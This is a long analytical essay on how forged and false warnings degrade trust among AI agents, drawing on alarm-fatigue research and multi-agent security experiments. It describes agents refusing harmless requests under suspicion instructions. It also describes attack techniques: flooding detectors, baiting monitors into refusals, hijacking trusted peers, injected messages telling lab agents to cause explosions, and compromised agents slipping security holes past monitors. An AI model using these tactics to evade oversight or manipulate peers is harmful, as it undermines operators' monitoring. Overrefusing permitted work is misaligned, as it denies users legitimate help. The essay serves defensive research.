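Making the detector a hundred times more precise raises credibility from 9% to 91%, but the forged warnings undo all of that improvement because they never pass through the detector.

Eighteen false warnings lower the credibility of a channel with two true ones to 10%, but it would take almost 900 to do the same to a channel with 99 true ones. The easiest channels to discredit are therefore those that carry few warnings, including channels reserved for rare and serious threats.

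Agents can partly avoid this by tracking the detector's alerts separately from peers' warnings. An attacker would then have to set off the detector with bait, which raises *f* itself.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Axelsson guessed that most operators would lose faith in a detector once half of its alarms were false. He based this on research in power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run an experiment on the question in computer security.

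*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarizes later research on alarms in general. When experimenters told people that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, people obeyed it at roughly those rates. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are real, because someone who obeys a random quarter of the alarms misses three quarters of the real emergencies. Other experiments found that people who could not check an alarm tended to obey all of them or none. People who could check did so more often when the alarm was unreliable, which slowed them down.

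The paper's own experiment used computer security alarms. The participants, recruited mostly through university mailing lists and courses, played junior analysts who each judged 50 alarms. Every alarm reported that someone had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins, and the participant decided whether to pass it to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were true for 25 participants, while only seven of the 50 were true for the other 26.

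| Median result | Half the alarms true | 14% of alarms true |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group took 40% longer and still passed on most of the true alarms, whereas Axelsson's guess would suggest that they would ignore them. Most of the drop from 80% to 33% in the share of passed-on alarms that were true comes from the base rate. The medians imply that the first group passed on about 21% of the false alarms it saw and the second about 28%. If the second group had also passed on 21%, only about 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been true. On average, both groups made about three quarters of their decisions correctly.

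This is weak evidence against warning fatigue, though. The session lasted an hour and nobody told the participants which alarms had been false, so they had little chance to learn to distrust them. Each participant had only seven true alarms, so the study could also have missed a moderate decline in detection. The second group did pass on a smaller share of true alarms on average, 69% compared with 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper, an earlier experiment with phishing emails did find worse detection, but only when 99% of the signals were false.

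### What happens in security teams and hospitals

Real security teams work with far less credible alarms than either group did. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years at a supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The team's monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which activity correctly matched one of the tool's rules but had a legitimate explanation.

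That figure makes the alerts look less useful than they were, because one attack can set off many of them. In November 2021, an attacker took over a database server at the centre and used it to probe other machines, which produced about 1,100 alerts. Even so, the alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

The same paper mentions the data breach at the retailer Target, where alerts went off before the attack and the security team did not act on them. We can't tell from a single case whether the team would have acted if there had been fewer alerts, although the failure is often blamed on fatigue.

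Hospitals provide better evidence because researchers can time nurses' responses to alarms. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of care on a children's ward, with 38 nurses and 100 patients. Of 11,745 alarms, only 50 required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. The typical response took 10.4 minutes.

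In earlier observations, 36 nurses responded more slowly when there had been more needless alarms in the previous two hours. *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (Bortz, 2017) reports that the later filmed study, which accounted for other influences, did not find this effect. Nurses reached the bedside in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They also came sooner to patients who had earlier had an alarm that needed intervention. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that responses slowed by 15% with each hour of a shift, and that the researchers thought years of needless alarms might matter more than a single afternoon of them.

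So the nurses seem to have judged each kind of alarm, and each patient, separately, rather than treating all alarms as equally unreliable. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) supports this on a smaller scale. Nine nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside a room, usually because they knew something reassuring, such as that a medical team was already with the patient. Someone who only counted ignored alarms would have called this alarm fatigue.

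In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which people have too many alerts at once to pick out the useful ones, and desensitization, in which the same alert loses its effect over time. They used three and a half years of records covering more than a million reminders about recommended care to 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But when the clinic introduced new reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months.

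These results favour overload, but they come from comparing clinicians who may have differed in other ways. The test of desensitization covered only six new reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' responses to a clinical trial recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitization seems to happen in some settings.

Low reported fatigue can also be a bad sign. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said the alerts in their records system caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them.

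If agents resemble these nurses and clinicians, an attacker gains less by repeating one false warning than by sending many different ones at once, or by forging the kind that still gets a quick response. But the hospital alarms were mostly accidental, and an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, can change tactics when its warnings are ignored.

### A bird that changes its false alarm

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, does change its behaviour. It follows other animals while they look for food and gives real alarm calls when it sees a predator. When one of the animals it is following finds good food, the drongo may give a false alarm, wait for the animal to run for cover, and take the food. Drongos in the Kalahari Desert get 23% of their food by theft.

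Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, tested how repeated false alarms affect pied babblers, one of the species that drongos steal food from. They gave the babblers food and played them three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were the same, the babblers went back to eating sooner after the third. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed away from the food as long as before, whether it was the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's.

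Wild drongos exploit this by changing their alarm calls when they try to rob the same target again. Each drongo has between nine and 32 alarm calls, many copied from other species. In 151 repeat attempts on the same target, drongos changed their call about three quarters of the time, and they were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed. According to Science News, switching calls made the next theft more than four times as likely to succeed.

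The babblers had learned to discount one particular sound, so the drongo could switch to another. Agents would have the same weakness if they learned to ignore warnings by topic. After ten false reports about libraries, the release agent might ignore the eleventh but still react to a report of stolen passwords. An attacker who can see which warnings get a reaction could switch to those.

Learning about the sender instead of the sound is a better defence. Flower and colleagues suggest that animals that recognize individual callers could judge a deceiver by its record across all its calls. Siberian jays do something like this. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays, which fled sooner and returned later when the voice belonged to a former member of their group than when it belonged to a neighbour or a stranger. Neighbours sometimes give false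 warnings to get at food. An agent could likewise give more weight to warnings from peers it has worked with, but an attacker can open new accounts or manipulate a trusted peer, and the equivalent is harder for a jay.

Context can help too. Tufted capuchin monkeys often ignore alarm calls that other monkeys give while competing for food, according to Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*. An agent could similarly doubt a warning whose sender would benefit from being believed. This works against a self-interested neighbour, but not when the agent can't tell who really sent the warning.

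The babblers tolerate the drongo's false alarms because its true ones are useful. If too few of its alarms were true, the babblers would do better to ignore them, and agents would do better to ignore an equally unreliable source of warnings.

### What fatigue means for a language model

A language model has no shift to get to the end of. If it receives exactly the same input, a thousand earlier alarms make no difference to its response. They can only affect it by leaving something behind, either in the text the model reads or in the software around it. (Someone could also retrain the model on records in which agents ignored warnings, but that is a slower process.)

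Repeated false alarms can affect detection first through the context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. If 99 false warnings and one true one arrive in the same session, the true one may get less weight, or the software may cut it out when it shortens the history. No one has measured this for warnings. The nearest result comes from Paul and Nandy's tests, where very long messages crowded out an agent's own instructions in 28% of attempts. If the session shows that the last 20 warnings were false, a model can also treat the next one as less likely to be true. Both effects end when the session does.

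Distrust lasts longer if the agent writes it down. After a month of false alarms, the release agent might note in its memory file that warnings on this channel are usually wrong. That note would affect later sessions, even if the attacker had stopped weeks earlier.

*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) suggests that such a line could have a large effect. The researchers gave simulated agents the same false statement from the same kind of source, but varied how much the agents were told to trust that source. The stated level of trust determined whether the agents believed the statement and acted on it. Low trust protected them from a falsehood, but it would presumably also make them reject a true warning. The researchers set the trust levels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would learn distrust from false alarms.

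Distrust can be dangerous when a warning is honest. *Four Bridges* (2026) studies a game in which one agent in a group knows which room is deadly. The 79 runs in which that agent behaved honestly included 237 uninformed agents. Those that expressed skepticism about the warnings entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%. Skepticism was common even in strong models, including Claude Opus 5, with 84% of its uninformed agents expressing it.

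The skepticism may not have caused the deaths, since an agent that already meant to enter a room might have argued against warnings about it. The researchers checked whether agents were skeptical because they had been assigned the deadly room before the first warning, but only 15 had been, and they were less skeptical than the rest. The agents also had not been through a series of false alarms, so the study shows that deaths can accompany distrust but not what causes the distrust.

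In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could send groups of agents zero, five or 20 false warnings, then a true one, and count how many agents act on it. To find the source of the effect, they could keep the earlier warnings in the context for some agents, leave only a memory note for others, and erase all record of them for the rest. Changing the topic of the last warning would test whether agents have the babblers' weakness.

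The other lasting change comes from operators, who can raise the detector's threshold or turn it off when they get too many alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and describes cases in which hospital staff deliberately disabled alarms. After the threshold is raised, an agent may be as willing as ever to act on a warning, but it won't receive warnings of attacks that fall below the new threshold.

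*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compares monitors that warn when an agent in a group is about to break a rule. At one threshold, a monitor using GPT-6 Astra gave no false warnings but caught only 1% of the violations. At its own threshold, a monitor using Gemini 4 Argon caught 66%, and 81% of its warnings were correct. An operator who was tired of false alarms and compared the monitors only on those would choose the GPT-6 Astra monitor, even though it missed nearly all the violations.

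The same comparison shows how a monitor's refusals can look like false alarms. A monitor using Fable 5.1 refused to answer 649 of 4,200 requests. When the researchers counted each refusal as a warning, 28% of the monitor's warnings were correct, compared with 78% when they left those requests out. An attacker who can plant bait that makes a monitor refuse might therefore be able to make its operators distrust it, and they may then raise its threshold or replace it.

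### Running out of checks

An attacker can also hide a real attack without changing anyone's trust. Suppose the repository team has time for ten careful checks a week. It normally gets ten warnings, two of them true, so it checks them all and finds both. The attacker now adds 90 false ones. If the team picks ten of the 100 at random, each true warning has a 10% chance of being checked. The team then finds 0.2 true warnings a week on average, and finds neither in about 81% of weeks.

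Every check in this example gives the right answer, but the team makes too few of them. In general, a team that makes *k* random checks on *N* warnings, of which *T* are true, finds *kT*/*N* true ones on average. Doubling the budget to 20 checks raises this average to 0.4, but the attacker can bring it back to 0.2 by sending another 100 false warnings. The attacker needs to send the flood only in the week of the real attack.

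Choosing well which warnings to check helps more. If a quick first look could discard 80 of the 98 false warnings and keep both true ones, 20 would remain, and ten careful checks would find one true warning on average. That is five times as many as ten checks made at random among all 100 warnings. But an attacker can learn which forgeries get checked and write more like them. Forgeries that closely resemble a real warning of the planned attack are especially useful to the attacker, because a team that learns to discard them may discard the real warning too.

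AI agents may be able to check many more alerts than people can. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that overwhelmed analysts investigate only some of their alerts, and examines whether language models can search the logs and tell true alerts from false ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent gets one alert, searches a working security database for evidence and decides whether a human should look at the alert.

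If checks were faster, an attacker would need more forgeries. But ALERT-BENCH gives agents one alert at a time, so it doesn't measure how they handle a flood of them. An attacker can also make each check take longer. In one experiment, a single poisoned document kept a shared safeguard busy for more than twelve minutes. If the agents in the example normally needed one minute for a check, 20 such documents would take them four hours instead of 20 minutes.

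### Flooding a detector with alarms

Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during working hours, because the guards are used to false alarms then. The burglar can take advantage of these false alarms without having to cause them.

Attackers can trigger false alarms in an intrusion detector on demand. In 2001, a program called Stick took the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, and generated harmless network packets that matched them. Each packet could set off an alert, so the alert for a real attack could be lost among thousands of false ones. The flood of packets could also overload the detector. Snort's developers responded by letting it ignore packets that weren't part of a real connection. This stopped the easiest version of the attack, but an attacker who opened real connections could still trigger the rules.

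Many agent systems are vulnerable by default to false alarms that are hard to filter out. A baited bug report comes from a real account, so nothing marks it as fake the way a missing connection did. If several agents read the report and each raises an alert, one piece of bait produces several alarms.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a related scenario in which an alert goes off whenever an agent takes more than 1,000 milliseconds to respond. An attacker slows the agent to 1,001 milliseconds every 10 to 15 minutes. No user would notice the delay, but it triggers four to six alerts an hour, or 80 to 120 with 20 agents. The operators mute these alerts for an hour, during which a real failure raises the response time to 2,500 milliseconds and no one is notified.

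These numbers are illustrative. The researchers used generative AI to come up with threats, which an expert reviewed, and they multiplied an assumed rate by an assumed number of agents. They did not count alerts in a running system or observe operators muting them. Still, the numbers show why groups of agents are vulnerable. At 120 alerts an hour, an operator would have 30 seconds for each, and an attacker could cause this by slowing each agent only a thousandth of a second beyond the limit.

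The scenario also depends on the system treating the alerts as 120 separate events. If it grouped alerts with the same likely cause, the operators might see one notice that all 20 agents keep slightly exceeding the limit. They could read it quickly, and the pattern would give them a reason to suspect an attack. But a real failure could also end up in a group that the operators have already dismissed. In this case, a rule that reopened the group when the response time jumped to 2,500 milliseconds would have caught the failure.

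## When is it worth acting on another agent's warning?

An agent should act on a warning if the harm this would prevent, weighted by the chance that the warning is true, is greater than the expected harm of acting on a false one. When a threat is serious and responding does little harm, this can mean acting on warnings even if most of them are false. An attacker can then forge many warnings before agents have a reason to ignore them. Two sets of experiments have measured parts of this trade-off in groups of AI agents. Instructions to be suspicious made agents refuse many harmless requests, while a monitor that blocked suspicious actions caused little disruption because agents could try again.

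### A simple model of a warning channel

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the release agent in the code repository receives *r* true warnings, *m* honest mistakes and *a* forged warnings a week, and can't tell them apart. Acting on a true warning gains *B*, the harm avoided minus any loss from responding. Acting on a false one loses *C*, and ignoring a warning counts as zero. If the agent acts on every warning, the channel is worth *rB* − (*m* + *a*)*C* a week.

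This is positive when *rB* > (*m* + *a*)*C*. Adding *rC* to both sides gives *r*(*B* + *C*) > (*r* + *m* + *a*)*C*. Acting is therefore worthwhile only while the channel's credibility, *r*/(*r* + *m* + *a*), exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). The channel becomes worthless when the number of forged warnings reaches *rB*/*C* − *m*.

Let *r* = 2, *m* = 3, *B* = 100 and *C* = 10. Acting is then worthwhile when credibility is above about 9%. The table shows the weekly value of three policies. The last one assumes a check that is always right and lowers the value by 1 per warning.

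| Forged warnings per week | Credibility | Act on every warning | Ignore every warning | Check every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 170 | 0 | 195 |
| 17 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 178 |
| 30 | 6% | −130 | 0 | 165 |

Seventeen forged warnings a week wipe out the channel's value for an agent that can't check them. At 30 forgeries a week, an agent that keeps acting on warnings loses 130 a week. An agent that ignores them avoids that loss, but it gives up the 170 a week it gained before the forgeries began and leaves two real attacks a week unanswered. The attacker benefits whether agents trust warnings too much or stop listening to them.

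Checking each warning before acting on it reduces the agent's loss from a forged warning from 10 to 1, and the attacker would then need to send 195 a week to make the channel worthless. If a check involves a loss of *k*, checking is better than ignoring the warning when credibility is above *k*/*B*, and better than acting immediately when credibility is below 1 − *k*/*C*. In the example, checking is the best policy when credibility is between 1% and 90%.

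Making false alarms less harmful also helps. Halving *C* to 5, perhaps by pausing a release instead of cancelling it, raises the break-even point from 17 forged warnings to 37. Halving the number of honest mistakes raises it only to 18.5, so a more accurate detector does little against this attack.

In evolutionary medicine, *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same rule to explain why defences such as panic and coughing so often occur when there is no danger. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms. That is an upper limit, since some noises will indicate a much higher chance than 1%, but it shows how many false alarms can be worth accepting.

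### When the number of forgeries is unknown

In the model, the agent knows how many warnings are forged, but a real agent has to guess. If the channel normally carries five warnings a week and suddenly carries 35, an attacker may have forged the other 30, or a real attack may be spreading and many agents have noticed it. The agent can't tell which from the count alone.

Any estimate can also go out of date, because attackers react to defenders. The fraud-detection paper *Configuration of Detection Software* points out that decision theory treats the fraudster's behaviour as fixed, while game theory lets it change in response to the firm's. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the two approaches and found that firms usually had lower costs with game theory, since decision theory often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive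 enough. But game theory requires hard-to-estimate facts about people's gains and losses. Decision theory needs only the probability of an attack, and it did as well or better when the two approaches recommended similar settings.

Suppose we add to the model that the attacker loses 1 by sending each forgery and gains 10 if the agent acts on it. If the agent always acts, the attacker sends more forgeries, and if it never acts, the attacker stops. The two sides settle where the attacker sends 17 forgeries a week and the agent acts on a random 10% of warnings. At that point the agent neither gains nor loses by acting, so the channel is worth nothing to it, and the attacker's average gain from another forgery equals the loss from sending it. If the loss from sending a forgery were close to zero, the agent would end up acting on almost no warnings.

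### When checks cause delay

Checking a warning can take too long to be useful. The relay game on Microsoft Research's platform was over in about twelve minutes, so a warning that took an hour to confirm would not have protected anyone.

Suppose checking a warning takes long enough that only part of the benefit *B* remains. If there are no forged warnings, checking beats acting immediately only if at least 87.5% of *B* remains. At 17 forged warnings a week, checking is worthwhile even if only 11% remains. Agents would therefore do best to act quickly in quiet periods and check when they are under attack, but an attacker can exploit this by striking in a quiet period.

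*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested models in a survival game. Four agents needed a four-part password to escape, and each knew one part. An agent could submit a password, pass, or pay a coin to check a teammate's part. A wrong password killed the agent that submitted it, but if nobody submitted one, the game killed an agent at random, so waiting was risky too. Three of the agents used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that sometimes made it wrong.

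In games with a fallible teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 5.6 times per game and survived 44% of the time. Of its deaths, 99% happened because nobody had submitted a password. GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times per game and survived 84% of the time. Chen therefore argues that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy.

The game is designed to penalize hesitation, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two smaller models, so its frequent checks may not be the only reason it did badly. And the agents were deciding whether to trust answers rather than warnings. Still, a team facing a fast attack is in a similar position, because waiting doesn't keep it safe.

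Models also pay for checks that can't help them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about unreliable partners, with every probability and cost stated so that the best choice at each step could be calculated. In 32 scenarios, the model could pay to test a partner but was better off not doing so. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 61 of them would not have helped even if they were free, because they would not have reduced later costs.

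Some models made the opposite mistake. In 42 other scenarios where a test was worth running, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it eight times. In a smaller set of scenarios, telling the models the exact probabilities didn't reliably help either. Haiku corrected six bad decisions but made five new ones. So an operator who gives agents an accurate figure for a channel's credibility can't assume that they will use it well. But GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios, so at least one model can reason this way when it has all the numbers. The partners in these scenarios were unreliable, but they mostly weren't trying to waste the model's budget, which a forger might do.

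### Rare catastrophes

When a threat is severe, acting on warnings of it can be worthwhile even if few of them are true. With *B* = 10,000 and *C* = 10, only about one warning in 1,000 has to be true. But catastrophic threats also tend to be rare, so an attacker may not need many forged warnings to push the rate below that threshold. If a true warning arrives once in 100 weeks, its average value is 100 a week, and about ten forged warnings a week would cancel that.

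The estimate behind this is also unreliable, because nobody can accurately measure the rate of an event that happens about once in two years. If the true rate were half as high, two forged warnings a week would be enough.

The average outcome may also be the wrong guide when a single loss would end the project. An operator might reasonably accept a warning channel that causes more losses than it prevents on average, much as people buy insurance. This is a better argument for checking alarms than for acting on every one, since an attacker can repeat any alarm that always triggers a response.

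Attackers can also exaggerate the stakes. If an agent takes *B* from the warning, a forger can make any response look worthwhile by claiming that millions of lives depend on it. The agent needs its own estimate of how bad the threat could be. For instance, a library that has no access to customer records can't leak them, however alarming the warning is.

### Forgeries sent at the right moment

The model gives every false warning the same cost, but an attacker can choose when to send one. Suppose holding a release usually costs 10 but 200 on the day of a major launch. One forged warning that day would cancel the benefit of both true warnings that week. The channel's credibility would still be 33%, well above the 9% threshold, so an agent that looked only at the average would see no reason to change its policy.

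The harm from responding to warnings can also build up, since a tenth halted release in one month probably does more damage than the first. In a similar problem from biology, *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models how animals respond to other species' alarms, including how an animal's falling energy reserves affect its decision to flee.

An attacker can also earn trust before exploiting it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a sender whose motives the receiver doesn't know. The sender builds a good reputation by providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point it can benefit from using that reputation to deceive the receiver. Suppose an attacker's agent sends 20 true warnings worth 5 each to the receiver, then a false one that causes a loss of 500. The receiver has a net loss of 400 from acting on the warnings, even though 95% of them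 were true.

An attacker can take over an honest agent with a long record and use it to send false warnings. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) proposes that agents judge their peers by past interactions, but acknowledges that they could then rely too much on a peer that is later compromised. The more an agent would lose by following a false recommendation, the less it should rely on the sender's good record.

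Timing may also affect how long distrust lasts. In Chen's game, when the scripted teammate was wrong in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate in the games where the teammate was right. When the two errors came in the first and fifth games, the share was 24%, about the same as for a teammate with no history. If warnings work similarly, an attacker could discredit a hijacked peer by sending its false warnings close together, or keep the peer believable by spreading them out.

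### What general suspicion costs

Operators usually can't set a credibility threshold for each warning, but they can make agents more suspicious in general. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of doing so by simulating a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a data analyst and a technician that controlled a robot. They ran the simulation on five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

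After the agents had started a normal research task, one of them received a malicious message with instructions to mix chemicals that would explode, and usually to tell the other agents to help. The researchers ran each of 12 versions of the message three times, for a total of 36 runs per combination of model and defence. An attack counted as successful if an agent ran code that made the robot mix the chemicals.

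Two of the defences were safety instructions. One told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the other also told them to alert their colleagues. The other two defences, which the researchers called vaccines, gave each agent false memories of handling malicious requests safely. In one version the agent had refused, and in the other it had also warned a colleague. None of the defences mentioned the explosion.

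In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests, such as studying how pesticide residues affect nerves, and counted how many the agents accepted. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Instruction to be careful | 87% | 52% |
| Instruction to be careful and alert others | 88% | 61% |
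| False memory of refusing | 83% | 88% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90% | 88% |

The instructions prevented some explosions but made agents much less cooperative. The effect was largest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, it had explosions in 19% of runs and accepted 92% of the harmless requests. With the instruction to alert others, it had no explosions but accepted only 17% of those requests. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both instructions seemed to make explosions more common.

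Whether caution is worth the extra refusals depends on how common attacks are. The plain instruction to be careful prevents about 10 explosions per 100 attacks and causes about 35 extra refusals per 100 harmless requests. If one unusual message in 100 is an attack, the instruction is worthwhile only if an explosion is at least 330 times as bad as a refused request. A laboratory explosion is easily that bad, but most office mistakes are not. The calculation is rough because it combines two separate experiments.

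The false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation. Perhaps a specific example helps an agent recognize an attack, while a general instruction makes it suspicious of anything odd. But the memory of simply refusing did not help GPT-4o mini, which had explosions in half its runs with or without it. The harmless requests were mostly about poisons and pollution, so suspicion may interfere with ordinary work less than these results suggest. The models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

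At least four of the 12 attack messages were false warnings. One claimed that terrorists had taken over the laboratory to make toxic gas, and that the agents had to neutralize the chemicals immediately. Peigné and colleagues don't report results for each message, so it's unclear whether false warnings worked better than the other versions, which included urgent orders from a client. In one run shown in the paper, agents that had been given a false memory of warning others as a defence didn't mix the chemicals as the attacker wanted, but they still passed on the false report of an emergency and told one another to stay alert.

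The experiment also provides weak evidence of what warnings between peers add to a defence. Alerts increased the share of runs without an explosion by less than one percentage point when added to instructions and by seven points when added to memories. Even the larger difference could be due to chance, and the memories with alerts described different incidents from those without, so the alerts may not be the cause.

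### How strict a monitor should be

A newer experiment measured a similar trade-off for a monitor with an adjustable threshold. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing attacks and defences in groups of agents. In one test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed bugs in a shared code repository while a compromised agent tried to insert security holes. A weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, gave each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the system blocked actions that scored above the threshold. At each threshold, the researchers ran 50 tasks with an attack and 50 without one.

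| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack | False blocks in 50 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 56% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 58% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52% | 27 |

At the strictest setting, 0.5, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless tasks. This did little damage because the agents tried again in a different way. They fixed slightly fewer bugs than without a monitor, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In terms of the model, *C* was close to the effort of a retry.

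As the monitor becomes stricter, it causes more false blocks for each additional attack it prevents. If one task in 100 is under attack, introducing the monitor at a threshold of 0.9 causes about 14 false blocks for each attack prevented. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 causes about 140 false blocks for each additional attack prevented, and lowering it again to 0.5 causes about 420. If a security hole does 100 times as much harm as a retry, the operator should stop at 0.9, but if it does 1,000 times as much, 0.5 is better. The estimates of 140 and 420 are very uncertain because each depends on a difference of only four or five successful attacks.

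Other defences can reduce agents' performance all the time, whereas a monitor does so only when it blocks something by mistake. Hagag and colleagues also tried having a second model summarize everything the agents' tools returned, so that the agents never read outside text directly. This reduced the share of bugs fixed by about nine percentage points even when there was no attack.

These results probably make monitors look better than they would be in practice. The attacks followed fixed templates, and no attacker adapted to the monitor or baited it into blocking honest agents, so the table doesn't show how many more false blocks an attacker could cause. Attacks by two agents working together succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor, seemingly because each agent's actions looked harmless on their own. Also, a coding agent can retry a blocked edit, but an agent quarantined by its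 peers usually can't lift the quarantine by trying again.

### Should agents err on the side of acting?

One argument for warning early is that a needless pause is much easier to undo than a theft of keys. Attacks can also spread faster than agents can investigate them, and an agent that stays silent until it is certain may leave its peers with nothing to act on. *Mind Viruses* reports that a brief warning in agents' instructions made them almost completely immune to self-spreading ideas. The researchers gave that warning before the attack, so the agents had no reason to doubt it, but the result suggests that a warning can help a lot when agents believe it. The false blocks in ORBIT suggest that some false alarms do very little harm.

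The argument for caution is that an attacker, unlike smoke, can learn what sets off the detector, and a lower threshold lets more forgeries through. An agent that acts at 9% credibility accepts about ten false warnings for every true one, and the attacker can choose what those false warnings are. A low threshold also makes sense only if responding works. In Emergence AI's Gemini town, a correct warning achieved little. If acting on a true warning gained only 25 instead of 100, two forged warnings a week would make the example channel worthless. The response can also do the damage itself, as when the release agent goes back to version 4.1 and installs the security hole. In that case *C* may be larger than *B*, and if it is, the agent should act only when the warning is more likely to be true than false.

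These positions conflict less if agents decide separately whether to send a warning and whether to act on one. When receivers check every warning, and each check counts as a loss of 1, a peer should report any suspicion that has more than a 1% chance of being true. When receivers act without checking, it should report only suspicions with more than a 9% chance. Agents can therefore send warnings on weaker suspicions if the receivers check first, or if the receivers' first response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. The release agent could pause the release on the reviewer's word alone, but it should not install version 4.1 until it has a separate reason to think that version is safe.

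## How can an agent check a warning without relying on its sender?

An agent can check a warning without relying on its sender by examining the evidence directly or by asking witnesses that the sender did not choose. A digital signature shows who sent a warning, but not whether it is true. Agreement among peers is good evidence only if they checked separately and don't share the same weaknesses, but AI models often make the same mistakes. In a simulated robot team whose members could re-measure one another's reports, more checking reduced the damage a dishonest member could do. But the robots couldn't check everything, and the dishonest robot's best strategy was to tell a few large lies where the others were unlikely to check.

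### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the release agent in the code repository accepted only signed warnings, an attacker could not get a warning accepted just by putting the reviewer's name on it. Signatures would also have stopped the researcher who posed as an agent's owner by changing a display name.

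Signatures don't help when the attacker gets the real reviewer to write the warning. Bob's signature on the accusation against Charlie would have been valid, and it might have made the accusation more convincing.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares stronger kinds of record. Automatic logging stops an agent from choosing what its own record contains. Signatures and outside witnesses stop the operator or the model's provider from altering the record. Attestation, a technical proof of which software produced a record, stops the provider from inventing one. These could help an investigator establish what Bob wrote and when, but they can't establish whether Charlie did anything wrong.

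A signature also covers only the exact text. If an agent summarizes a warning, the original signature no longer matches, and the next reader can check only the summarizer's signature. Yang and colleagues point out that the origin of a claim can be lost even when each exchange in a chain is valid. Microsoft Research saw this happen when an attacker told one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another and report back. The agent turned this short instruction into its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the other agent disclosed its user's medical schedule and a disability accommodation, and nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker. In the same way, an honest agent that believed a false warning could restate it and sign the new version, leaving no sign of who sent the original.

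Expressions of doubt can also get lost. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory systems for agents with an unverified statement that a user named Alice had become an administrator. Both systems stored all five phrasings of the statement as confident, dated records. Agents that saw these records granted 67% of the requests that exceeded Alice's real clearance. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines a similar loss, in which a claim of authorization reaches a monitor without its "unverified" mark. In the repository, a suspicion that version 4.2 is malicious could be recorded as fact within a week. To prevent this, each warning could state who saw the evidence first-hand, and agents that pass it on could be required to copy that statement unchanged.

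### How many reports to require

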